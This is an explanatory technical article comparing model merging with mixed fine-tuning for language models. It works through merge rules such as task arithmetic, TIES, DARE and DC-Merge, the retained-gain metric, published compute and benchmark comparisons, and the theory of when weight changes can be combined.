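# Merging separately trained models as an alternative to mixed fine-tuning, and how far the evidence reaches

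## Two ways to give one model several skills

A developer who wants a language model to improve at several things usually trains one model on all the tasks together. The alternative is to merge separately trained models, and the two approaches can be combined. Merging builds one neural network out of several existing ones by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2018. Merging became more widely used with large pretrained language models, because people could merge models fine-tuned for entirely different tasks.

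### Weights, and ways of changing them

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained weights, typically with far less data and a narrower aim.

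Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with fixed completions, raising the probability that the model gives to each completion.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts instead of from supplied answers. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the update makes high-reward attempts more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a second network trained on human preferences. When it comes from an automatic check instead, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the version that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a verifiably correct answer receives a fixed reward and anything else receives zero. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a graded reward for code. A program that passes all its unit tests (short automatic checks of what the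 code does) receives 1.0, one that passes a fifth of them receives 0.2, and a reply with no valid code block receives −1.0.

An agentic task takes more than one step. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a link. The surrounding software, called the environment, carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. In a software repair task, for example, the model may inspect files, execute commands, read the output and refine its fix (*WAR*, 2026). *RollArt* (2025) puts complex agentic tasks at up to 30 to 100 turns. RL on such tasks therefore needs a working environment for every attempt, which SFT on stored examples does not.

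### Both routes on one example

Suppose a developer has a chat model that follows instructions reasonably well but writes mediocre code, calls tools with the wrong arguments, and refuses harmless questions that are worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

With mixed training (also called joint or multi-task training), the developer gathers programming problems with unit tests, tool-use environments, and a set of harmless and harmful prompts with the desired replies. The developer then chooses the proportions and trains on all three sources in one run, and every update changes the same weights. If coding improves and refusals get worse, the developer changes the proportions and trains again.

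Fix-then-merge starts with three copies of the same base checkpoint. The developer trains one copy only on programming, one only on tool use, and one only on refusals. A merge rule then combines the weights of these three specialists into a single set; the simplest rule averages the three values of each weight. The developer tests the merged model and may adjust how much each specialist contributes, but does not train again.

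The base checkpoint is usually not a raw pretrained model. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) first trained one model with SFT on a mix of all their domains. They then forked it into three RL runs (instruction following, tool calling and general use) and merged the results. One pipeline can therefore use both mixed fine-tuning and merging, at different stages.

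Merging can cause interference, where adding one task's weight changes reduces performance on another task. Tasks can also conflict in mixed training by pulling the same weights in different directions, but the optimiser uses data from all the tasks and can move towards a compromise. The specialists in a merge are trained separately, so their training can't adjust for these conflicts.

Ensembling and on-policy distillation also combine specialists. An ensemble runs all the specialists on each query and pools their outputs, so it takes several times as much computation as a merged model, which takes only as much as one specialist. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own outputs to match the token probabilities of one or more teachers. It can replace the merge step, but it requires more training.

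### What each route needs

| | Mixed training | Fix-then-merge |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All of it in one place, in chosen proportions | Each specialist's data, wherever its owner keeps it, plus test data for every skill |
| Environments | All of them available to the same run | Only those of one skill per run |
| Compute | One long run, repeated if the balance is wrong | One run per skill, cheap arithmetic, many evaluations |
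| Other people's models | Their weights alone are no help | Usable, if the weights are available and share the base checkpoint |

Published comparisons differ on which route takes less compute. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares them on a model with 4 billion weights and five domains. The five specialists took 15,778.5 GPU hours in total, and the mixed run took 10,050.6. But each specialist trained for 400 steps, or 2,000 altogether, against 1,000 for the mixed run, so much of the saving comes from less training. The paper reports that mixing needs 58.3% of the GPU hours, but this counts 1,451.9 hours of distillation toward the separate route. Without distillation, which a plain weight merge doesn't need, the figure is 64%. Tsymboi and colleagues found the opposite at 32 billion weights. Their joint RL run from the shared SFT checkpoint fell behind the merge on tool calling and instruction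 following, and the joint run that roughly caught up had 1.7 times the budget of the others.

The work of testing merged models is easy to overlook. Cohere tracked about 500 evaluation metrics for its final model, and *Command A* reports that evaluation, not merging, is the bottleneck, because every candidate merge has to be run on the benchmarks.

The one advantage of merging that mixed training cannot match is access to other people's models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, found 427 compatible checkpoints on a public repository. They tried adding each one's weight changes to their own models for four text-classification tasks, without needing anyone's training data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain that required no extra training. The architectures have to match, and a shared starting point matters a great deal. Even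 a shared starting point may not be enough. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) warns that averaging fails when models drift far from it, for instance after long further training on different domains.

### Why developers train separately

One reason to train models separately and then merge them is organisational. Cohere trained six specialists, including code, safety and multilingual ones, with different teams working in parallel. The domains differ in how much data exists and in which algorithm suits them, with verifiable rewards used for mathematics and code, and preference pairs for safety and languages. Separate runs let each team tune its own recipe. The teams couldn't work entirely independently, though, because small inconsistencies in style or formatting between the specialists' data were enough to make one specialist damage another in the merge. Cohere therefore added a little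 cross-domain data to every specialist's training.

Privacy is another reason to merge models. *Deep Model Fusion* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the motives for the whole field, since an organisation can contribute trained weights without sharing the data behind them.

Merging can also appeal to people who want to fix a single failure in an existing model. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, describe a project that kept producing variants of a small decision model, each of which fixed one kind of failure. Every variant required a training run, a fresh test of everything else and another file. Merging the variants seemed likely to avoid that. In their case retraining took about five minutes on one consumer GPU, so mixed training was practical, and it also beat every merge they tried. Merging is more appealing when a run is expensive. Tsymboi and colleagues note that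 adding a capability requires one more specialist and a search over merge coefficients, whereas joint RL would require a new search for the right balance among all domains.

The difficulty of running many RL environments at once is probably the strongest reason to train models separately, but it hardly applies to SFT. Mixing SFT data is easy, and Tsymboi and colleagues found that one SFT run on everything came close to, and sometimes beat, models trained on a single domain. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that operates computer screens and plays games, calls joint RL across its domains unstable and computationally prohibitive because they differ in available actions, task length and the resources each attempt takes. Uneven length can leave most of the hardware idle, because synchronous training can't update the model until the slowest attempt finishes. *WAR* cites a measurement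 in which the longest response in a batch could be tens of times longer than the median. *MintAct* (2026) adds that mixed-domain runs have to hold a set sampling ratio across domains to stay stable, which is awkward when some environments respond much more slowly than others.

Mixed agentic RL is still possible. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on tens of thousands of environments from more than 20 domains, mixed within each batch. This approach had a higher average completion rate than the other strategies the report compares.

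### Task vectors and retained gain

A task vector, as Ilharco and colleagues call it, is a specialist's weights minus the base checkpoint's weights, position by position. If one weight was 0.50 before the coding run and 0.53 after it, the coding task vector is 0.03 at that position. Adding the whole vector to the base checkpoint reproduces the specialist exactly. Merge rules differ in how they scale, trim and combine these vectors.

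To judge a merge, one needs to know how much of each specialist's improvement is still there. Retained gain measures this:

retained gain = (merged score − base score) / (specialist score − base score)

The merged model performs as well as the specialist at 100% and only as well as the base checkpoint at 0%. Values above 100% and below 0% both occur.

*To Mix or To Merge* supplies a real case. On a tool-calling benchmark the base checkpoint scored 50.05, the tool-use specialist 59.14, and the plain average of all five specialists 53.17. The merged model thus had 90% of the specialist's score, which sounds like success. But training had added 9.09 points and only 3.12 of them were left, a retained gain of 34%. The rest of that 90% was there before any specialist existed. (Plain averaging was the weakest rule in the comparison; another rule, applied to the same five specialists, scored 61.73,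 above the specialist itself.)

Many merging papers report only the merged model's score divided by the specialists' score, a ratio that makes merging look good. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, give 98.9% for pairs of image tasks. On one of their image models, the pretrained network averaged 48.3% accuracy across the eight tasks and the specialists 90.2%, so a network with no fine-tuning would have a ratio of about 54%. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out a more serious problem, which is that the ratio can favor a less accurate merged model. Specialists with barely any training, at about 60% accuracy, merge into a model that also scores about 60%, a ratio near 100%. Better specialists at 90% might merge into a model at 85%, which is far more useful but has a ratio of only 94.4%.

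*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) merged many LoRA adapters (small fine-tuned low-rank additions to each weight matrix) and found that tasks on which the base model was already accurate lost less in the merge. This is a second reason that benchmarks with high base scores make merging look better than it is.

Retained gain also has weaknesses. A merged model can keep 100% of a barely trained specialist's negligible gain, so the raw scores still matter. When the specialist's gain is small, noise dominates the ratio. In *To Mix or To Merge*, plain averaging kept 33% of the coding gain on one edition of a programming benchmark and 83% on the next. Khan and colleagues, who use the same ratio, treat it as meaningful only where the specialist clearly improved. Even then, one of their merges kept 42%, with an interval from 3% to 63%. An average can also hide which problems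 the model solves, so *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) counts how many of a specialist's correct answers the merged model also gets right.

### Three jobs under one name

People use the word merging for at least three different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

The easiest case for merging is averaging several runs on one task. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same image model many times with different training settings, then averaged the weights of the runs that improved the result. The averaged model reached 90.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 90.78% for the best single run. All the runs had learned the same task, so there was no competing task to erase the skill.

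Fix-then-merge has to combine different skills, which is harder. Each specialist has a skill that the others lack, and a plain average shrinks every specialist's changes.

Merging can also restore an ability that fine-tuning damaged. Cohere found that specialists lost the ability to handle long documents after training on short ones, and recovered a significant part of it by merging each specialist with the model it came from. This kind of merge involves only those two models, and the choice is how far to move the specialist back toward the original. The refusal complaint could involve either use of merging. Adding a separately trained refusal specialist would be combining skills, while merging the original model back in would be restoration if the coding run had damaged the model's refusals.

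The evidence on whether merging separately trained models can replace mixed fine-tuning consists of theory about when separate weight changes add up, experiments on image classifiers and small language tasks, direct comparisons of the two methods in larger language models, and developers' accounts of their agents. The evidence is least settled for agents. *UI-TARS-2* reports that simply interpolating the weights of RL-trained agents produces a model that performs almost as well as the best specialist in each domain, while *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that existing merge rules, which were designed around SFT, degrade RL-trained agents.

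## How merged weights are computed

The tool-calling scores in *To Mix or To Merge* show that the rule for combining specialist models can matter as much as the models themselves. Merge rules differ mainly in how they handle weights that changed in only one specialist and weights that changed in opposite directions in two specialists.

A model with four weights is enough to show both cases. Suppose two specialists have these task vectors:

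A = (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0.1)

B = (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1)

Only A's training changed the first weight, and only B's changed the second. The specialists' changes conflict on the third weight and agree on the fourth.

### Plain averages and model soups

Averaging the specialists' weights is the same as adding the average task vector to the base checkpoint:

merged = (θ₁ + … + θ_N) / N = base + (τ₁ + … + τ_N) / N

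Here θᵢ stands for the weights of specialist i and τᵢ for its task vector. In the example, the merged model differs from the base checkpoint by (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The fourth weight keeps its full change because both specialists made it. The first keeps only half of A's change, although nothing in B's training opposed it. Averaging N specialists divides a change made by only one of them by N. With five specialists, A's 0.8 would shrink to 0.16.

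The same shrinkage occurs in real models. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found that when a weight mattered to exactly one of eleven specialists, the average change to it could be close to zero, because the other specialists had barely moved it. In the same paper, averaging pairs of specialists trained from T5-large, an older language model, lowered performance by about 10%. Merging the same pairs with rules that avoid the shrinkage hardly lowered it.

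Model soups, which average several runs on one task, use the same formula. A uniform soup averages every run. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the runs by their accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start with the best run.
3. Try adding the next run to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until every run has had its turn.

A greedy soup can never score below the best single run on the held-out data. Wortsman and colleagues set aside about 2% of the ImageNet training images to choose which runs to include. With 72 runs of one image model, the uniform soup scored 79.97%, the best single run 80.38%, and the greedy soup 81.03%. Selection helped on images like those used for selecting, but it slightly lowered the score on five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches, where the greedy soup scored 50.75% and the uniform soup 51.45%.

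### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a single number, the scale λ:

merged = base + λ (τ₁ + … + τ_N)

Setting λ to 1/N gives the plain average, and setting it to 1 gives the plain sum, which in the example is (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The sum gives the first two weights their full changes, but it moves the fourth twice as far as either specialist did. The third ends up at 0.2, although A's training moved it to −0.3 and B's to 0.5. No λ corrects all four weights, because a λ small enough to correct the fourth also shrinks the changes to the first two.

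Ilharco and colleagues choose the scale λ by building a merged model for each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, testing all 21 on held-out data and keeping the best. A separate scale for each task might work better, but eight tasks with 21 values each would mean about 38 billion combinations. They found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied a great deal between merges.

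Yadav and colleagues report the best scale, λ, for merging T5-large specialists. It was 0.9 or 1 with two tasks and 0.5 with all seven, whereas plain averaging of seven specialists would use 1/7, or about 0.14. The best scale falls much more slowly than 1/N as the number of tasks N grows, presumably because the benefit of keeping each specialist's own changes outweighs the harm from some overshoot on the changes they share.

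A rule-of-thumb value for λ sometimes performs much worse than one chosen by searching on validation data. On eight image tasks with a small model, Yadav and colleagues measured 60.4% for task arithmetic with λ fixed at 0.4, below the 65.8% for plain averaging. Tuning λ on validation data raised the result to 70.1%. On T5-large, tuning made no real difference (73.5% fixed, 73.3% tuned).

### Fisher-weighted averaging

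Task arithmetic applies one scale to every weight. Matena and Raffel, in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, instead give each specialist more influence over the weights that its own outputs depend on most. For each weight j, the merged value is

merged(j) = Σᵢ λᵢ Fᵢ(j) θᵢ(j) / Σᵢ λᵢ Fᵢ(j)

Each λᵢ is an optional setting for how much specialist i counts overall. Fᵢ(j) is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in weight j alters the probabilities that specialist i assigns to its outputs. To estimate it, one runs the specialist on examples from its own training set, computes the gradient of the log probability of an output with respect to each weight, squares it, and averages over the examples. The outputs come from the specialist's own predictions, not from the correct labels. This takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

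Suppose the first weight in the example has Fisher information 9 in specialist A and 1 in specialist B. The merged change is then (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.72, compared with 0.4 from the plain average.

Matena and Raffel derive the formula by treating each specialist's training as evidence about where the weights should be, and approximating that evidence with a bell curve centred on the trained values. The merged weights are the ones that are jointly most probable under all the curves. If every curve has the same width in every direction, this gives the plain average. Fisher information makes a specialist's curve narrow for the weights that matter in that model, so the merged model stays closer to the specialist's values for those weights.

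A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store except in the smallest networks. The method keeps only the diagonal, so it ignores how weights interact. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison on the eight image tasks, Fisher averaging reached 68.3%, better than the plain average but worse than task arithmetic with a well-chosen λ.

### TIES

TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) addresses both cases in the example. It applies these three steps to the task vectors and then scales the result.

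1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. With two entries kept, A becomes (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0) and B becomes (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0).
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total. The totals here are (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0), so the sign is positive for the first three weights.
3. Average what agrees: for each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign. This gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0).

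In the form that *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives, the result for each weight is

merged = base + λ × (1/|S|) Σ τ̂ᵢ, summed over the specialists i in S

where τ̂ᵢ is a trimmed change and S is the set of specialists whose trimmed change has the elected sign.

The average excludes zeros, so a change that only one specialist made keeps its full size. But TIES loses changes in the other two positions. On the third weight, it keeps B's change in full and drops A's. On the fourth, both specialists made the same small change, and trimming removes it.

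The case for trimming is that most of the changes seem to do very little. Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of entries in each of eleven task vectors, and average performance was about the same as with all the entries. Reversing the signs of the large entries greatly reduced performance, while reversing the signs of the other 80% had little effect. But when they removed one part of the method at a time, trimming and sign election mattered less than the other parts. On T5-base, the full method scored 74.5, compared with 73.0 without trimming, 73.1 without sign election, 72.6 when the average included the zeros, and 72.0 with λ left at 1. Much of the benefit seems to come from not shrinking the changes.

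Sign conflicts also occur between models trained on the same task. Ten public checkpoints for one task disagreed in sign about as often as checkpoints for different tasks did. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a large network can learn one task in several ways, so two runs may move the same weight in opposite directions and both succeed.

### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) drops random entries from each task vector before another rule merges the vectors. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1−p). With p = 0.5, the surviving entries double, so A could become (1.6, 0, 0, 0.2). If two specialists each keep a random tenth of their changes, few of those changes affect the same weights.

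The rescaling keeps the expected output of a layer the same. An entry of size δ becomes δ/(1−p) with probability 1−p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still δ. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so the expected sum doesn't change either. In one 7-billion-weight mathematics model, dropping half of the entries without rescaling reduced the similarity between the new and original internal activations to about 0.85, and dropping 90% reduced it to 0.68. With rescaling, similarity stayed above 0.95 even at 90%.

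DARE leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged, but any particular draw can be far from it. The standard deviation of each entry after DARE is |δ|√(p/(1−p)), which is three times the size of the entry at p = 0.9 and about ten times at p = 0.99. These errors are independent, so many cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, but they are harmless only if the original changes were small. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, in which a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked with 99% of its changes removed, while versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed at that rate. The method worked when changes stayed within about 0.002, as they usually did after SFT, and could fail when they were larger.

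It is less clear how much DARE improves a merge. On small text-classification models, it changed the average scores of five merge rules by −0.03 to +0.84 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-weight specialists by task arithmetic, DARE raised one programming score from 18.29 to 23.17 but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58.45 to 56.48.

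DARE made a larger difference before TIES. A TIES merge of an instruction-following specialist and a mathematics specialist scored only 15.77 on GSM8K, against 64.22 for the mathematics specialist alone and 66.34 for task arithmetic. Applying DARE first raised the TIES result to 36.16. Yu and colleagues suggest that trimming by size discards important changes. The sign election may also have contributed, because the instruction specialist's changes were nearly three times as large as the mathematics specialist's and so would have determined the sign in most cases where the two disagreed.

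An edit may not need to be random in every respect. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that an edit can treat positive and negative changes differently and still preserve performance. On this account, the edit only has to be random with respect to each change multiplied by the gradient of the loss, a product that approximates the change's effect on the loss.

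### Rules that work on whole matrices

TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a long list of unrelated numbers. Most of a network's weights are in matrices, one or more per layer, and many newer merging rules use that structure. *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) sorts most earlier work into methods that divide the weights into subspaces and methods that optimise how much each specialist contributes.

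The subspace methods usually start from the singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u), with a strength σ called the singular value. The u patterns are all at right angles to one another, as are the v patterns. In a typical task vector, a few pieces are strong and the rest are weak.

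In *DC-Merge* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a merged model keeps a skill if it keeps the directions of these pieces, even when their strengths change. As a test, they gave all the pieces in each of eight image specialists the same strength. The specialists kept between 87% and 99% of their accuracy. The merge rule they built on this result, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, handles each matrix as follows:

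1. Decompose each specialist's change and keep its r strongest pieces.
2. Make their strengths more equal, for instance by replacing each with the average, so that a few strong pieces don't drown out the rest.
3. Collect the input and output patterns of all the specialists and adjust them until they are at right angles to one another. Together they form a shared coordinate system, which the paper calls a cover space.
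4. Express each specialist's change in these coordinates, and merge the results entry by entry with task arithmetic or TIES.
5. Set to zero every entry that links one specialist's input patterns to another specialist's output patterns.
6. Convert the result back to ordinary weights and add it to the base checkpoint.

The older rules therefore still apply, but they now operate in the new coordinates. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on eight image specialists trained with LoRA, measuring accuracy relative to the specialists. Ordinary task arithmetic reached 61.7%. Evening out the strengths raised this to 69.1%, the shared coordinates alone raised it to 68.1%, and both together raised it to 73.8%. Step 5 was especially important for fully fine-tuned models, adding 5.6 points with 8 tasks and 10.6 points with 20.

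DC-Merge has a smaller advantage over other matrix-based rules. On eight fully fine-tuned tasks with the smallest model, task arithmetic averaged 70.8% and TIES 75.1%. TSV-M, which makes the specialists' subspaces orthogonal, reached 85.9%. Iso-CTS, which evens out the strengths after combining shared and task-specific directions, reached 86.2%, and DC-Merge reached 87.1%. Iso-CTS was slightly ahead on the two larger models with eight tasks. Most of the improvement over task arithmetic and TIES thus comes from working with singular vectors, which all three matrix-based methods do. DC-Merge also works on a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, where its retained gain over eight tasks works out to 63%, compared with 41% for task arithmetic.

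One weakness of DC-Merge is that it keeps the same number of directions for every specialist. *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026) argues that specialists need different numbers because some spread their changes over many directions and others over few.

All the experiments described here merged models trained by supervised methods. RAM and SAR-Merging are merging rules designed for specialist models trained with RL.

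### What the rules require

All these rules combine weights position by position, so the specialists must have the same architecture. If fine-tuning added a new part to one model, such as an output layer for its own set of labels, there is nothing to merge it with. Matena and Raffel merge only the shared body and keep a separate output layer for each task.

The specialists must also start from the same base checkpoint, or averaging may mix unrelated units. Reordering the units inside a network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same job with different units in each position. Li and colleagues cite a case in which averaging two independently trained image networks equally gave an error rate close to 90% on a ten-class task, which is no better than guessing. Some methods reorder one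 network's units to match the other's before averaging, but finding the right order is slow and takes a lot of computation. Specialists that share a base checkpoint usually don't need this step.

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE also need the base weights of the exact model each specialist was fine-tuned from. Yu and colleagues tested a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 after further training on 500 billion tokens of code. When they subtracted Llama 2's weights instead of Code Llama's, the differences were several orders of magnitude larger, and dropping just 10% of them with DARE cut the model's score on a programming benchmark from 63.41% to zero. Someone could easily make this mistake with a downloaded model whose training history is poorly documented.

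### Whether tuned merging is still free of data

Researchers often call these rules data-free. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026), for example, uses task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV-M as its data-free baselines. The arithmetic itself needs no data, but most of the rules have settings that someone has to choose.

| Rule | What one has to choose | Data usually involved |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | Nothing | None |
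| Greedy soup | Which runs to include | Held-out examples |
| Task arithmetic | Scale λ | Validation examples for every task |
| Fisher averaging | Importance of each specialist | Training examples for every task |
| TIES | Share of entries kept, scale λ | Validation examples, or a fixed recipe |
| DARE | Drop rate p, plus the next rule's settings | Validation examples |
| DC-Merge | Number of pieces r, smoothing, plus the inner rule's settings | Depends on the inner rule |

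Yadav and colleagues proposed a fixed recipe for using TIES without validation data, which keeps the top 20% of entries and sets λ to 1. They found these values by a search on eleven language tasks and then applied them unchanged to other models and tasks, so the recipe relies on data, but not from the tasks being merged. On the larger image model, it matched the tuned version at 86.0%. On T5-base, it scored 69.7%, about four points below the 73.9% reached by tuning on validation data.

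Choosing one scale from 21 candidates is a very weak form of fitting, because a single number can't store a skill and leaves little room to overfit. Merging becomes harder to distinguish from training as the number of settings grows. Wortsman and colleagues also tried a learned soup, which finds the mixing proportions by gradient descent on held-out data. The best version used separate proportions for each layer. This is training, though it adjusts far fewer numbers than fine-tuning does.

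A small experiment in the appendix of *TIES-Merging* helps test whether validation examples are more useful for training a merged model than for tuning the merge. Yadav and colleagues took the plain average of eleven specialists, which scored 58.0, and trained it on 32 validation examples per task, raising its score to 65.2. On the same tasks, task arithmetic tuned on validation data reached 63.9, and tuned TIES reached 66.4. Ordinary mixed training on a few hundred examples therefore helped about as much as a careful merge rule. The specialists were fine-tuned with a method that only rescales activations, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

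Choosing λ requires test examples for every skill. This is a small burden for a developer who already has them, but it matters more when developers merge models because nobody is allowed to share data, and when researchers compare merging with mixed training. In such a comparison, researchers should give the mixed run the same validation examples, for instance to set its data proportions, and should not use the final benchmark to choose either method's settings.

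## Theory of when separate weight changes can be added

Every merge rule depends on each specialist's weight changes still working when combined with the others' changes. This can fail because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two weights that both start at 1. Raising either weight to 2 adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3 rather than 2. Researchers have explained why merging often works anyway by appealing to linear mode connectivity, weight disentanglement, or a close relation between task vectors and gradients. These explanations differ in their premises and predictions.

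### Linear mode connectivity

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights:

θ(s) = (1 − s) θ_A + s θ_B, for every s from 0 to 1

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits the term "linear mode connectivity" to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019). According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), they found that large image networks end up in one linearly connected region if they share their first epochs (passes over the training data). Pretraining seems to have a similar effect. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (*What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, 2020) found that models trained from the same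 pretrained weights stay in one basin of low loss and close together in weight space. Models trained from random weights end up in different basins and make different mistakes, according to the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022).

This explains model soups well, because all the runs in a soup have the same loss. It explains much less about combining skills. A coding specialist and a refusal specialist minimise different losses, and the merged model has to do well on both. Even if the coding loss were a perfect bowl, convexity would guarantee only that

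L_coding(average) ≤ (L_coding(θ₁) + … + L_coding(θ_N)) / N

If the other specialists are no better at coding than the base checkpoint, this guarantees at most 1/N of the coding specialist's reduction in loss, or a fifth with five specialists.

Task arithmetic also tends to produce weights outside the region that the connectivity results describe. The merged weights lie between the base checkpoint and the specialists only if the number of specialists times the scale λ is at most 1. With the best λ for Yadav and colleagues' seven T5-large specialists, the product was 3.5. Connectivity between the specialists doesn't explain why weights so far outside that region should work.

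### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state the condition in terms of the model's outputs. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. With θ₀ for the base checkpoint and α_t for the scale on task t, a network f is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t)

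where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the D_t. On a coding input, the merged model then gives exactly the output of the base checkpoint plus the coding vector alone. On an input from none of the tasks, it gives the base checkpoint's output.

This is equivalent to the task vectors not interfering, so it defines success without explaining it. For two tasks, it can be measured by the disentanglement error, which is how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant task vector. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured this error on CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and text. It was small near the base checkpoint and grew once the scales exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best scale is usually below 1.

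The assumption that tasks have separate inputs fits chat models poorly. A question about how to kill a process is both a programming question and a test of when the model refuses, so the definition doesn't determine how the merged model should respond.

#### Why linearity is not the explanation

A simpler hypothesis was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation:

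f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f gives the change in output per unit change in each weight. In the linear model, the effects of two task vectors add because no term multiplies τ_A by τ_B. Training this model is equivalent to using a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, measured here by the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀).

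Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the hypothesis by applying task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the linear approximation. If fine-tuning were linear, this should have made little difference. They also tried tangent-space fine-tuning, which trains the linear approximation itself. The table gives average accuracy on eight image tasks after adding all eight task vectors.

| | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
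|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors, ordinary network | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors, linear approximation | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The linear approximation lost 10 to 14 points, so the merged models were using nonlinear effects that the neural tangent kernel leaves out. Tangent-space fine-tuning nevertheless gave the best merges. It made the tasks more disentangled and recovered most of the single-task accuracy that linearising an ordinary specialist loses. But a developer has to choose it before training the specialists, and it slows training. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) reports 0.70 seconds per training iteration on the smallest model, against 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning.

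Linearity isn't sufficient either. The effects of two task vectors can add up perfectly while the coding vector still changes the outputs on refusal prompts. Iurada and colleagues therefore add a requirement for the linear model:

τ_tᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x that belongs to another task

When this requirement isn't met, tangent-space fine-tuning can make merging worse. On T5-Large it reached 69.4% after merging, against 75.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Checking the requirement directly requires data from the other tasks, so Iurada and colleagues approximate it by training only the weights to which the base checkpoint's outputs are least sensitive. This method leaves 90% to 99% of the weights unchanged, and it raised the merged score to 79.1%. It relies on roughly the same weights being insensitive for every task. In support of this, removing a tenth of the weights, chosen using one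 task's data, did little harm to performance on the other tasks.

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the merge with specialists that all started from the same random weights. On the smallest model, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to make merging work. How pretraining produces disentanglement is still an open question.

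### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, connect merging directly to mixed training. Let L_t be the average loss of task t over a fixed training set, and η the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set before each update, so one epoch is one update:

θ_t = θ₀ − η∇L_t(θ₀), which means τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ₀)

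Adding the task vectors with scale λ gives

θ₀ + λ Σ τ_t = θ₀ − λη Σ ∇L_t(θ₀)

The right-hand side is one update of mixed training on the summed losses, with learning rate λη, so the two methods produce exactly the same weights.

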